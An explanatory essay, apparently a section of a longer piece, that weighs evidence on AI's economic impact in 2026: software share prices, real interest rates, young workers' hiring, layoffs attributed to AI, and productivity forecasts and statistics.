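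AI is therefore the most likely cause of most of Stack Overflow's recent collapse. But a programmer can switch to a chatbot without cancelling a contract, moving data or persuading a colleague, while a company replacing its accounting software has to do all three. The collapse is useful evidence of how fast people leave when switching is easy, but it is a poor guide to when they might abandon paid software.

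### The sell-off of February 2026

Investors have reacted more strongly than software buyers. On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released additions to Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, that could automate legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis tasks. The next Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, fell by nearly 18%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). LegalZoom fell 19.7%, and RELX, another supplier of legal data, fell 14%.

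Shares in Atlassian, which sells the project-tracking tools Jira and Trello, fell 35% in a week, according to *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026), a post on the economics blog The Market Monetarist. The post's figures for the falls in Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom shares, 16% and 20%, are close to those Reuters reported.

Anthropic's product was probably not the only cause. The Edge Singapore reported that a fund of software shares had already lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008. Thomson Reuters shares had fallen about 22% in 2025. Reuters reported in *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) that software and services companies had lost about $830 billion in value over the six trading days to the Wednesday.

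Share prices depend on what investors expect companies to earn over many years, so they can fall steeply while sales are still growing. In a simple model of a company that pays out all its profit,

share price = next year's profit ÷ (required return − expected growth)

Suppose next year's profit is $5 a share and investors require a return of 8% a year. If they expect profits to grow by 4% a year for ever, the share is worth $125. If they lower that forecast to 3%, it is worth $100, 20% less. A fall like the one in Thomson Reuters shares therefore doesn't require investors to believe that AI can replace Westlaw, let alone lawyers. An analyst at Schroders, an investment firm, gave Reuters the more modest reason that if AI lets businesses manage with fewer staff, software companies that charge for each user will sell fewer subscriptions.

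The Market Monetarist instead points to general nervousness about expensive technology shares. It argues that if investors had expected AI to replace office workers, bank shares should have risen because banks would save so much, but bank shares did not rise. However, competition might force banks to pass the savings on to customers, and investors could expect software suppliers to lose business without expecting AI to replace office workers.

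Sales have held up since then. Thomson Reuters (2026) reports that its third-quarter revenue rose 10% from a year earlier, and 9% in its legal division. Its shares traded at about $90 on the day of the crash, according to Marchese's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*. They were at about $118 in early November, according to *Thomson Reuters Corporation (TRI) Stock Analysis* on the investment site InTickers. That is above the price just before the crash (roughly $109) but below the price at the start of the year (roughly $134).

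Atlassian's shares jumped by more than 30% in August, as SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian stock skyrockets more than 30% as cloud growth roars back* (2026) reports. In November it reported quarterly revenue of $1.77 billion, up 24% from a year earlier, but its shares dropped by about $30 within minutes because it forecast growth of only about 13.75% for the full year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Atlassian Q1 2027* (2026) attributes much of that slowdown to customers moving from an older version of Atlassian's software to the online one, a shift that has little to do with AI.

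LegalZoom did worse, with its shares down 34.4% for the year by 6 May, according to *The Claude Crash and Its Lasting Impact* (Killacky, 2026). It was the only one of four legal companies whose shares kept falling after the crash. LegalZoom sells routine documents to people without a lawyer, so a chatbot competes with it more directly than with Westlaw. It has also become a partner of Anthropic, the company that alarmed its investors. Law Gazette reports that on 24 February, Anthropic announced a direct link between Claude Cowork and LegalZoom, and demonstrated how Thomson Reuters had used Anthropic's tools to rebuild its own legal assistant.

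The results at Thomson Reuters and Atlassian are some evidence that investors overreacted in February, but weak evidence about the 2030s, which matter more to a share price than one year's sales. Subscriptions and other recurring sales make up 88% of Thomson Reuters' revenue, so customers who want to leave may first have to wait for a contract to end. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a threat until sales fall.

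### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

Even perfectly informed share prices would be hard to interpret. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that rapid growth would raise both companies' future profits and the interest rate investors use to discount those profits, so share prices could rise or fall. They propose watching long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

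People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and those who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save for the years after that. In both cases people lend less and want to borrow more, so real interest rates should rise. Economists write the relation as

r = ρ + g/σ

- *r* is the real interest rate over some period.
- ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, either because they are impatient or because they may not live to see it.
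- *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
- σ (sigma) measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. Economists call it the elasticity of intertemporal substitution.

Suppose ρ is 1% and σ is 1. If people expect consumption to grow by 1% a year, the real interest rate is 2%. If they expect 30% a year, which is how Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well, the rate is 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add about five percentage points through ρ, even without any growth.

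Real rates were far below that when Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly wrong. The Federal Reserve publishes updated real rates, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

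A low rate is much stronger evidence against people being certain of a boom than against their seeing a modest chance of one. A 30-year rate depends on average growth over all 30 years. If everyone expected growth of 2% for 20 years and then 10% for ten years, average growth would be about 4.7%, and the rate in the example above would be 5.7% instead of 3%, a rise of 2.7 points. If people gave that boom a one-in-five chance, the rate would rise by 0.4 points. This is less than a fifth of the rise under certainty because savers care most about having money in futures where they stay relatively poor.

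Other causes easily move rates by more than 0.4 points. The 30-year US real rate was below zero in March 2022 and reached 1.6% by December, as central banks fought inflation. Ageing populations and longer retirements also affect rates by changing how much people save. We could therefore notice if investors became convinced that explosive growth was coming soon, but probably not if they raised their estimate of its probability from 5% to 20%.

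### Why rates might stay low anyway

Rates could also stay low because few investors have thought about transformative AI, and those who have may have little to gain by betting on it. Suppose a trader expects transformative AI in 2035 and bets that long-term rates will rise. The trader makes a lot of money if other investors come to agree by 2030, but otherwise the bet pays off only when the trader is dead or already so rich that the money hardly matters. A commenter on an appendix by Chow and colleagues adds that no financial analyst gets paid to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

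Faster growth might not discourage saving either. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if AI leads to new products people badly want, money in the future will remain valuable even to people who are much richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that economic growth "is not really one thing". Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more when they might lose their income.

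The most serious objection concerns who gets the gains. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the economist Caleb Maresca models an economy in which AI automates most human labour. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. One interpretation is that AI makes shareholders rich, while people who live on wages fear for their income and put more money into safe bonds.

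In the first version of their argument, Chow and colleagues replied that wealthy people have more influence on asset prices, so their wish to spend early should raise rates even if only they get rich. They also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting almost everyone. The second reply is less convincing for growth of 11%.

Bond yields have moved in the direction Maresca's model suggests. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) compared yields on US government bonds, the returns buyers can expect, before and after 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. Yields fell mostly around releases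 after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

So investors seem to react to AI news, but in the opposite direction from what the simple formula predicts for faster growth. Under a standard model, their reaction implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also consider Maresca's explanation, and the possibility that AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. The bond investor PIMCO likewise thinks AI could lower rates for years even if it eventually raises growth. The bond data can't show which explanation is right.

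Andrews and Farboodi report in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. That would fit Maresca's explanation if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely. Anyone who cites interest rates as evidence about AI therefore needs to say who they expect to benefit. Faster growth should raise rates if most households benefit, but it could lower them if mainly shareholders do.

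## Jobs, hiring and pay

Whether most households gain from AI depends largely on what happens to jobs and pay. Employment figures are easy to find but hard to interpret, because a tool that makes workers more productive can either cut or add jobs in a trade.

### Why the same tool can cut jobs or add them

Suppose 1,000 web designers each build ten websites a year, at a price of $6,000 per site. AI then doubles the number that each designer can build. What happens to their jobs depends on how far the price falls and how many more websites people buy as a result. Economists measure buyers' response with the price elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon). If it is the same at every price,

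new quantity = old quantity × (old price ÷ new price)^ε

If competition halves the price, sales grow by a factor of 2^ε. Each designer now builds twice as many sites, so the number of jobs changes by a factor of 2^ε ÷ 2.

| Buyers' response | ε | Price | Websites sold | Designers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | | $6,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Weak | 0.5 | $3,000 | 14,100 | 710 |
| Proportional | 1 | $3,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
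| Strong | 1.5 | $3,000 | 28,300 | 1,410 |
| Strong, but the price falls only by a quarter | 1.5 | $4,500 | 15,400 | 770 |

Productivity doubles in every case, yet jobs fall by 29%, stay the same or rise by 41%. Someone who saw only the employment figures in the proportional case might conclude AI had done nothing. In the last case, buyers respond strongly to prices, but sellers keep half the saving and nearly a quarter of the jobs disappear. Employment is therefore weak evidence about productivity unless we also know how prices and quantities changed.

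The example assumes that every website still needs a designer. If AI could do the whole job alone, extra demand would create no work for designers. Rapid job growth in a trade is therefore evidence against full automation, but not against a large gain in productivity per worker.

### An earlier search for an automation revolution

People were predicting huge job losses from automation well before ChatGPT. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) looked for signs that an automation revolution had already begun. They used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019. The reports came from O*NET, a US government database of occupations.

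They reasoned that a new kind of automation should change how much work machines do, which jobs they do it in, or what happens to pay and employment in those jobs. They found none of these changes. Pay, employment and other researchers' ratings of jobs' vulnerability to automation together explained about 15% of the variation in how automated jobs were. The 25 most useful job features in O*NET explained about 55%. The best predictor was whether equipment set the pace of the work, which suggests old-fashioned mechanical automation. The best predictors did not change over the two decades.

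Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, gain or lose pay or employment. *Automation*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, reports that only one of six tests gave a statistically significant result, and that one linked more automation to higher employment.

This design could have detected a broad change in the kinds of jobs that machines took over. If software had started to automate legal research and copywriting on a large scale, the speed of equipment should have become a worse predictor of how automated a job was. The design was less able to detect a rise in total automation, because experts' standards may have drifted. An office that seemed highly automated in 1999 might have seemed ordinary in 2019. Scholl and Hanson acknowledge that such drift could hide a large increase. Their finding about the kinds of jobs is more secure, because a uniform drift wouldn't change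 how jobs rank against each other.

The design also had fewer than two reports per occupation over 20 years, so it could easily miss a short surge in one occupation. An average effect of zero could hide gains in some occupations and losses in others, as in the web design example. Because each report describes a whole occupation, it can't show whether employers stopped hiring beginners.

Scholl and Hanson concluded that workers would have little to fear even if an automation revolution came. That goes beyond their evidence, since a technology that writes and reasons may not affect jobs the way faster machinery does. Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* includes a note from May 2025 that five more years of data changed the results little. Those data would still mostly predate AI agents.

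### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Newer studies can examine changes within occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect.

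Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

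The gap arose because firms hired fewer of these young people, not because they dismissed them more often. Departures fell in both exposed and less exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts, not as proof that AI was the cause. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to expand. Remote work may also have made beginners harder to train, and the pandemic disrupted the education of recent graduates. The researchers tested such explanations by comparing the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, using firms with records back to 2018 and adjusting for differences between the occupations. The ranges in the table are based on the paper's standard errors.

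| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from earlier rate changes, which mainly affected industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. The gap also kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall, which is a second argument against interest rates as the explanation.

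Adjusting for education halves the gap, and chance could explain the rest. This is the most serious weakness in the argument that AI caused the gap, but it is hard to know what the adjustment removes. If language models are best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, comparing only jobs with similar shares of graduates removes part of AI's effect. Young workers in exposed jobs that rarely require a degree also fared worse, which disruption to university courses can't easily explain.

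Firms also hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. By November 2022, the first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 came later, so over-hiring explains the start of the decline much better than the rest of it.

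A 2022 change in US tax rules may also have discouraged companies from hiring programmers, because they could no longer deduct the full cost of software development immediately. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the results, and excluding technology firms shrinks them only slightly, so the tax change is unlikely to be the main cause.

Data on how people use AI provide more direct evidence. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tended to hand tasks over, and the link was weaker for older workers. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain that pattern.

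The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. From 2022 to 2024, it was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The range for the survey estimate is from 5.5 points lower to 1 point higher. ADP's customers are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. Small new businesses, which are rare in ADP's data, may have hired some of the missing young workers.

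*What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), points out that hiring in jobs exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, when AI could do very little. An earlier version of the ADP study found that, with extra controls, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. AI is a much more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one.

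### What happened at Danish firms that adopted chatbots

An exposed occupation may contain many firms that don't use AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked Danish workers about their own and their employers' use of it. Their survey in late 2024 covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists and office clerks. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

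They then compared how earnings and hours changed for chatbot users and for similar non-users. An event that affects both groups equally, such as a rise in interest rates, cancels out.

The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2%. The same held for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large gains in productivity. Workers' tasks did change, and 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks.

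Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment in Denmark had fallen in occupations exposed to AI, which a US tax rule can hardly explain. But employers that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not cut young people's jobs or reduced hiring any more than other employers had. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the losses should be largest where workers used chatbots most.

The comparison is imperfect because about 40% of workers had used a chatbot even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them, so the two groups of employers were less different than they might seem. A firm might also stop hiring because it expects to use AI later. The data are weak evidence about 2026 because they end before agents became widely available.

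The Danish data are better evidence about the earlier period. A large gap had already opened in the ADP data by the end of 2024, when Danish firms with chatbots were hiring young people much as other firms were. That makes it doubtful that AI use caused most of the early American decline, but it doesn't explain why the gap has widened since then. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the Danish study with records from 2025 and 2026, when many firms had agents that could complete a junior employee's tasks.

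### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report its main estimate, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had stayed on its 2005–2019 path. The researchers write that firms never hired these workers.

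There were about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 4.5% fewer than the 33.4 million expected if the earlier trend had continued. The gap depends heavily on this baseline. If underlying growth had been about 0.7 percentage points a year lower after 2019, perhaps because the population was ageing, there would be no gap.

The report also shows, without relying on a projection, that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026. Across the wider economy, that share hardly changed.

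The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Comparing total employment with its old trend can't separate their effects from AI's. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) also notes that white-collar industries had been shedding jobs for three years, starting long before AI threatened such work on a large scale. On the other hand, if firms were only correcting their over-hiring, employment should have stopped falling when it returned to its old trend, unless that trend overstated normal growth.

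Output in these industries kept growing while employment fell, so output per worker rose. We would expect this if AI made office workers more productive and demand responded weakly, but also if firms had employed too many people in 2022.

Programmers provide a more specific test. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, found that growth in programmer employment slowed sharply after ChatGPT's release, even after adjusting for trends in the industries that employ programmers. A downturn at technology companies therefore can't be the whole explanation. The adjustment doesn't rule out a tax rule aimed at software development, however, because that could affect programmers in every industry. Programmer employment was still growing, but at little more than half its earlier rate, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*.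 SIEPR reports that job postings for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to July 2026. Demand for programmers may be recovering because cheaper code makes more projects worthwhile.

### Small effects overall

Federal Reserve economists have so far found little effect of AI on the labour market as a whole. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects as "small and somewhat mixed", with some impact on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, think the evidence better fits an economy still building AI infrastructure than one in which AI is broadly displacing workers. Neither paper rules out large effects later, and both rely mostly on data from before summer 2026.

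AI could have a large effect on beginners' employment but only a small effect on total employment. In the ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 hold less than 10% of the jobs, and about 57% of those were in exposed occupations at the start. If young workers' employment in these occupations had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment would be at most about 1.2% higher (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). Even if AI caused the entire gap, ordinary economic fluctuations could easily hide a change that small.

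Studies disagree on whether unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, which suggests a general slowdown. But Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found a larger rise in more exposed occupations, especially among young people. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, which agrees with the payroll evidence on hiring, but they were not losing jobs faster.

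The choice of exposure measure may explain part of the conflict, since SIEPR used one from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. Unemployment figures by occupation also leave out some of the people most likely to be affected. Statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one isn't counted under any occupation.

### Why pay has barely moved

So far, AI's effects seem to have appeared first in hiring, although Alex Imas expected them to appear in wages before employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only small differences in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI, and no clear link between exposure and starting pay for young recruits. Their data exclude bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some exposed jobs, so the data would not show a cut in either.

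Average pay can also be misleading when hiring changes. An office with five juniors on $60,000 and five seniors on $120,000 has average pay of $90,000. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to $97,500, though nobody has had a raise.

Stable pay isn't strong evidence that AI has no effect, because employers rarely cut salaries and may find it easier to leave a post empty. AI could also raise pay in some occupations and lower it in others, leaving the average unchanged. If it takes over the simple parts of a job, the people who remain need more skill and may earn more. If it takes over the difficult parts, more people can do the job and pay may fall.

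### When companies blame AI for layoffs

Many companies now say they are cutting jobs because of AI. SIEPR cites a June 2026 news report that AI had become the most common reason given for job cuts. These announcements are weak evidence that AI can do the work, partly because executives have a motive to blame AI. Investors will probably prefer a company that says it has become more efficient to one that admits it hired too many people or has poor sales. Even Sam Altman, who has an incentive to promote what AI can do, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs.

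Cutting jobs "because of AI" can also mean several things. A company may dismiss staff to free up money for data centres, in which case AI caused the cuts but has not replaced anyone. Or it may cut jobs now because it expects AI to do the work next year. Only a cut that follows successful automation supports a claim about what AI can already do.

Layoff announcements are also a biased sample. A company that uses AI to expand has no layoffs to announce, and one that stops recruiting graduates may not announce it. Since most of the evidence points to reduced hiring, counting layoffs could exaggerate AI's effect at some firms and miss it at others. In the Census Bureau's survey, only 5% of firms reported any effect of AI on their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

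A company that has really replaced 500 support staff with AI should be able to show that it resolves as many customer problems as before, at least as well, without paying an outside call centre to do the work. It should still be able to show this a year later, without having rehired the staff.

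## National productivity statistics

When firms hire fewer people but produce as much as before, output per hour, or labour productivity, rises. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that labour productivity in businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

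The last step in the argument is whether AI had anything to do with this. To judge that, we need to know how large an effect to expect and how large an effect must be to be visible in the statistics.

### How cheaper tasks add up

Most forecasts rest on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In its simplest form,

TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's costs affected × average cost saving

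If AI makes tasks that account for 10% of all costs 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 2% fewer resources. To add one percentage point a year to productivity growth for ten years, AI would have to make tasks that account for a quarter of all costs 40% cheaper.

Daron Acemoglu splits the formula into four inputs, whose product is a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) uses the same formula and gets 0.68 points a year. The inputs in the table come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column shows how Acemoglu's 0.66% changes as Aghion and Bunel's inputs replace his one after another.

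| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain after this replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Average saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

No single input more than triples, but together they make the forecast ten times as large.

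Exposure makes the biggest difference. Acemoglu relies on a 2023 study of which tasks a language model could make much faster. Aghion and Bunel prefer one based on ratings of the abilities each job requires.

Acemoglu's 23% comes from research on computer vision, which found that AI would pay for itself in only 23% of suitable tasks at the prices of the time. Using that figure for a whole decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about half within ten years.

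Acemoglu estimates the saving by averaging the results of two experiments, one on writing (40%) and one on customer support (14%). Aghion and Bunel add the GitHub Copilot experiment, which found a 56% speed-up, and use the larger gain for customer support that workers reached after a few months.

### Which inputs are out of date

The 23% figure is the most outdated. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times as efficient each year, so even a 22% annual fall in costs looks far too slow. In the computer-vision study's fastest scenario, costs halve every year and AI pays for itself in about 80% of suitable tasks within a decade. That may be too optimistic for AI in general, because computing is only part of the cost. Soto and colleagues point out that a firm also has to connect AI to its own systems, and cheaper chips don't reduce the cost of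 that work.

The savings of 27% and 40% are for chatbots and autocomplete from 2023 or earlier. Programmers using agents probably save more now, though no trial has yet shown how much. There is even less evidence for most other office work.

Exposure is harder to update. The 2023 ratings predate useful agents, so 20% is probably too low for the early 2030s. But the 60% figure measures how far jobs draw on abilities that AI has, not the share of tasks that AI can speed up, so it isn't an update of the 20%.

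Updating the other inputs doesn't close the gap. If we keep Acemoglu's assumption that AI affects 20% of the economy, but raise the share of those tasks where AI pays to 80% and the cost saving to 40%, the forecast rises to only 0.34 percentage points a year. To get a much higher forecast from this formula, AI would have to affect far more than 20% of the economy or cut costs by far more than 40%.

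Korinek and colleagues estimate how much AI could raise productivity and GDP by 2030 under different scenarios. In their extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, people use it for 60% of the work on those tasks, and it makes that work about 55% cheaper. Total factor productivity (TFP) is then 13.4% higher than it would be without AI. GDP rises more, by 32%, because firms also invest in much more equipment. In the modest scenario, TFP rises by 0.7% and GDP by 1.6%. Korinek and colleagues don't estimate how likely each scenario is. In a survey of 10,980 American adults, the median respondent's answers were close to the middle scenario, in which GDP is about 8% higher.

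### Other forecasts and objections

The formula is an approximation because when AI makes a task cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their money on it, and further savings then count for less. The error is small compared with the disagreement over inputs. In the extreme scenario, simple multiplication gives a TFP gain of 14.4% instead of 13.4%.

The Baumol effect also holds back average productivity growth, because industries that improve slowly, such as care for the elderly, take up a growing share of spending. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) allows for this effect in its projections for 65 US industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

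Forecasts of AI's contribution to labour productivity growth range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year, according to a review cited by the economists Haskel and Corrado. Most use a form of task-by-task accounting. The estimate from Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on records of how people use Claude, is 0.7 to 1.8 points, as *AI Economics* (2026) reports.

Economists can also estimate AI's effect from past data instead of guessing about tasks. Haskel and co-authors start from recent trends in spending on software, data and other intangible assets. According to a talk summary from the research institute MS2Discovery, their central estimates are up to 1 percentage point of extra productivity growth a year in the United States and 0.3 in Europe. Aghion and Bunel compare AI with earlier technologies. They estimate that it would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the computer boom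 in the US, and 1.3 if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s. This method assumes that AI is comparable to those technologies, which is the point in dispute.

A stronger objection to Acemoglu's forecast is that it leaves out new inventions, because Hulten's theorem only adds up savings on the things people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that AI could speed up research, and that even a mild speedup might double productivity growth. Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and find that it adds little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6%, because laboratories still need people to do physical work and discoveries take years to accumulate. They call this a likely lower bound, since the model leaves out some ways in which better AI could speed up AI development. The objection therefore applies more to the 2030s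 than to the statistics of 2026.

### How large an effect has to be before anyone can see it

Productivity growth varies from year to year for many reasons, including recessions and measurement errors. Let *s* be the standard deviation of annual growth, which is roughly how far a typical year falls from the trend, and let *d* be the extra growth from AI. Average growth over *n* years has a standard error of *s* ÷ √*n*. Researchers usually want an effect to be at least two standard errors before they rule out chance, so

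n = (2s/d)²

If *s* is 1.2 points, an extra 0.3 points a year would take 64 years to detect, and an extra 2 points a year would take less than two years.

Official annual figures for US labour productivity in the 2010s give an *s* of about 1.0. The table compares the two values and, for simplicity, treats a TFP gain as an equal gain in labour productivity.

| Extra growth per year (points) | Who forecasts something similar | Years needed if *s* = 1.0 | Years needed if *s* = 1.2 |
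|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Acemoglu | About 820 | About 1,200 |
| 0.3 | Acemoglu's formula with the updates above | 44 | 64 |
| 0.68 | Aghion and Bunel | 9 | 12 |
| 1.0 | Haskel and co-authors | 4 | 6 |
| 2.0 | Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario | 1 | 1.4 |

These waiting times are optimistic because they assume that good and bad years arrive independently, that growth is no more erratic now than in the 2010s, and that only AI changes the trend. An effect of exactly two standard errors would also pass the test only half the time, because random variation lowers the measured figure as often as it raises it. For an 80% chance of detection, the wait roughly doubles.

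The formula also assumes that we know the trend without AI. If we estimate that trend from ten earlier years, the estimate has its own error, which doesn't shrink however long we wait afterwards. With an *s* of 1.0, an effect below about 0.63 points a year would therefore never pass.

National productivity figures can test only claims of large effects. If AI were adding five percentage points to annual productivity growth, a single year's data would be enough to show it. Economists could dispute an effect of two tenths of a point for decades. Unremarkable statistics are therefore strong evidence against an economy-wide boom today, but almost no evidence against a modest benefit.

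### What explains the recent pickup

From the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, US labour productivity grew by 2.3% a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is 0.8 percentage points faster than in the business cycle from 2007 to 2019, but only 0.1 points faster than the average since 1947. How much productivity growth has improved therefore depends on which period one treats as normal.

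If the trend is known to be 1.5%, the formula gives about six years to detect an acceleration of 0.8 points, and almost seven have passed. But if we estimate the trend from the 12 years of the previous cycle, the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors. The acceleration is probably real, though we can't establish it from the national totals alone.

AI doesn't explain the timing of the pickup in productivity growth very well. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), dates the faster growth from mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. Investment in AI was still small then, while Americans had been changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates since the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues similarly conclude that the pickup mostly reflects causes older than generative AI, and that AI's effect on national productivity has so far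 been small. Their paper came out in November 2026, but they finished most of the analysis in June, so it is of little use for interpreting the latest figures.

Timing can show what started the acceleration, but not what is sustaining it. Syverson notes that AI may have started contributing later, and that this becomes more plausible the longer fast growth lasts.

Comparing industries might reveal such a contribution. Syverson finds that industries where more firms use AI have had a larger pickup since 2019, but the link is weak enough that it could be chance. Retail is the main exception, with low AI use and a large pickup. The link is more than twice as strong without retail, but dropping an industry because it doesn't fit can create a false pattern, and Syverson warns against relying on this result. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, also find faster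 growth where AI adoption is higher. But a few industries account for most of the national gain, and AI adoption explains little of the shift.

Productivity is growing faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but Soto and colleagues caution that the gap between more and less exposed industries has been fairly stable over time. They suggest watching for it to widen.

### Economists who credit AI with more, and with less

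Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study of young workers, argued in February 2026 that the take-off in productivity was finally visible. Fortune (2026) reports that the government had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If fewer people produced the same output, each must have produced more, but the 403,000 jobs removed from the estimate are only about 0.25% of all payroll jobs, and the revision doesn't show why employers needed fewer people. The economist Alex Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains found in individual studies weren't yet appearing in national data, but he changed his mind in March and now thinks the revised data show signs of them.

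Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, disagreed with Brynjolfsson in February and still did in October. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes him as seeing no sign that AI had raised productivity growth.

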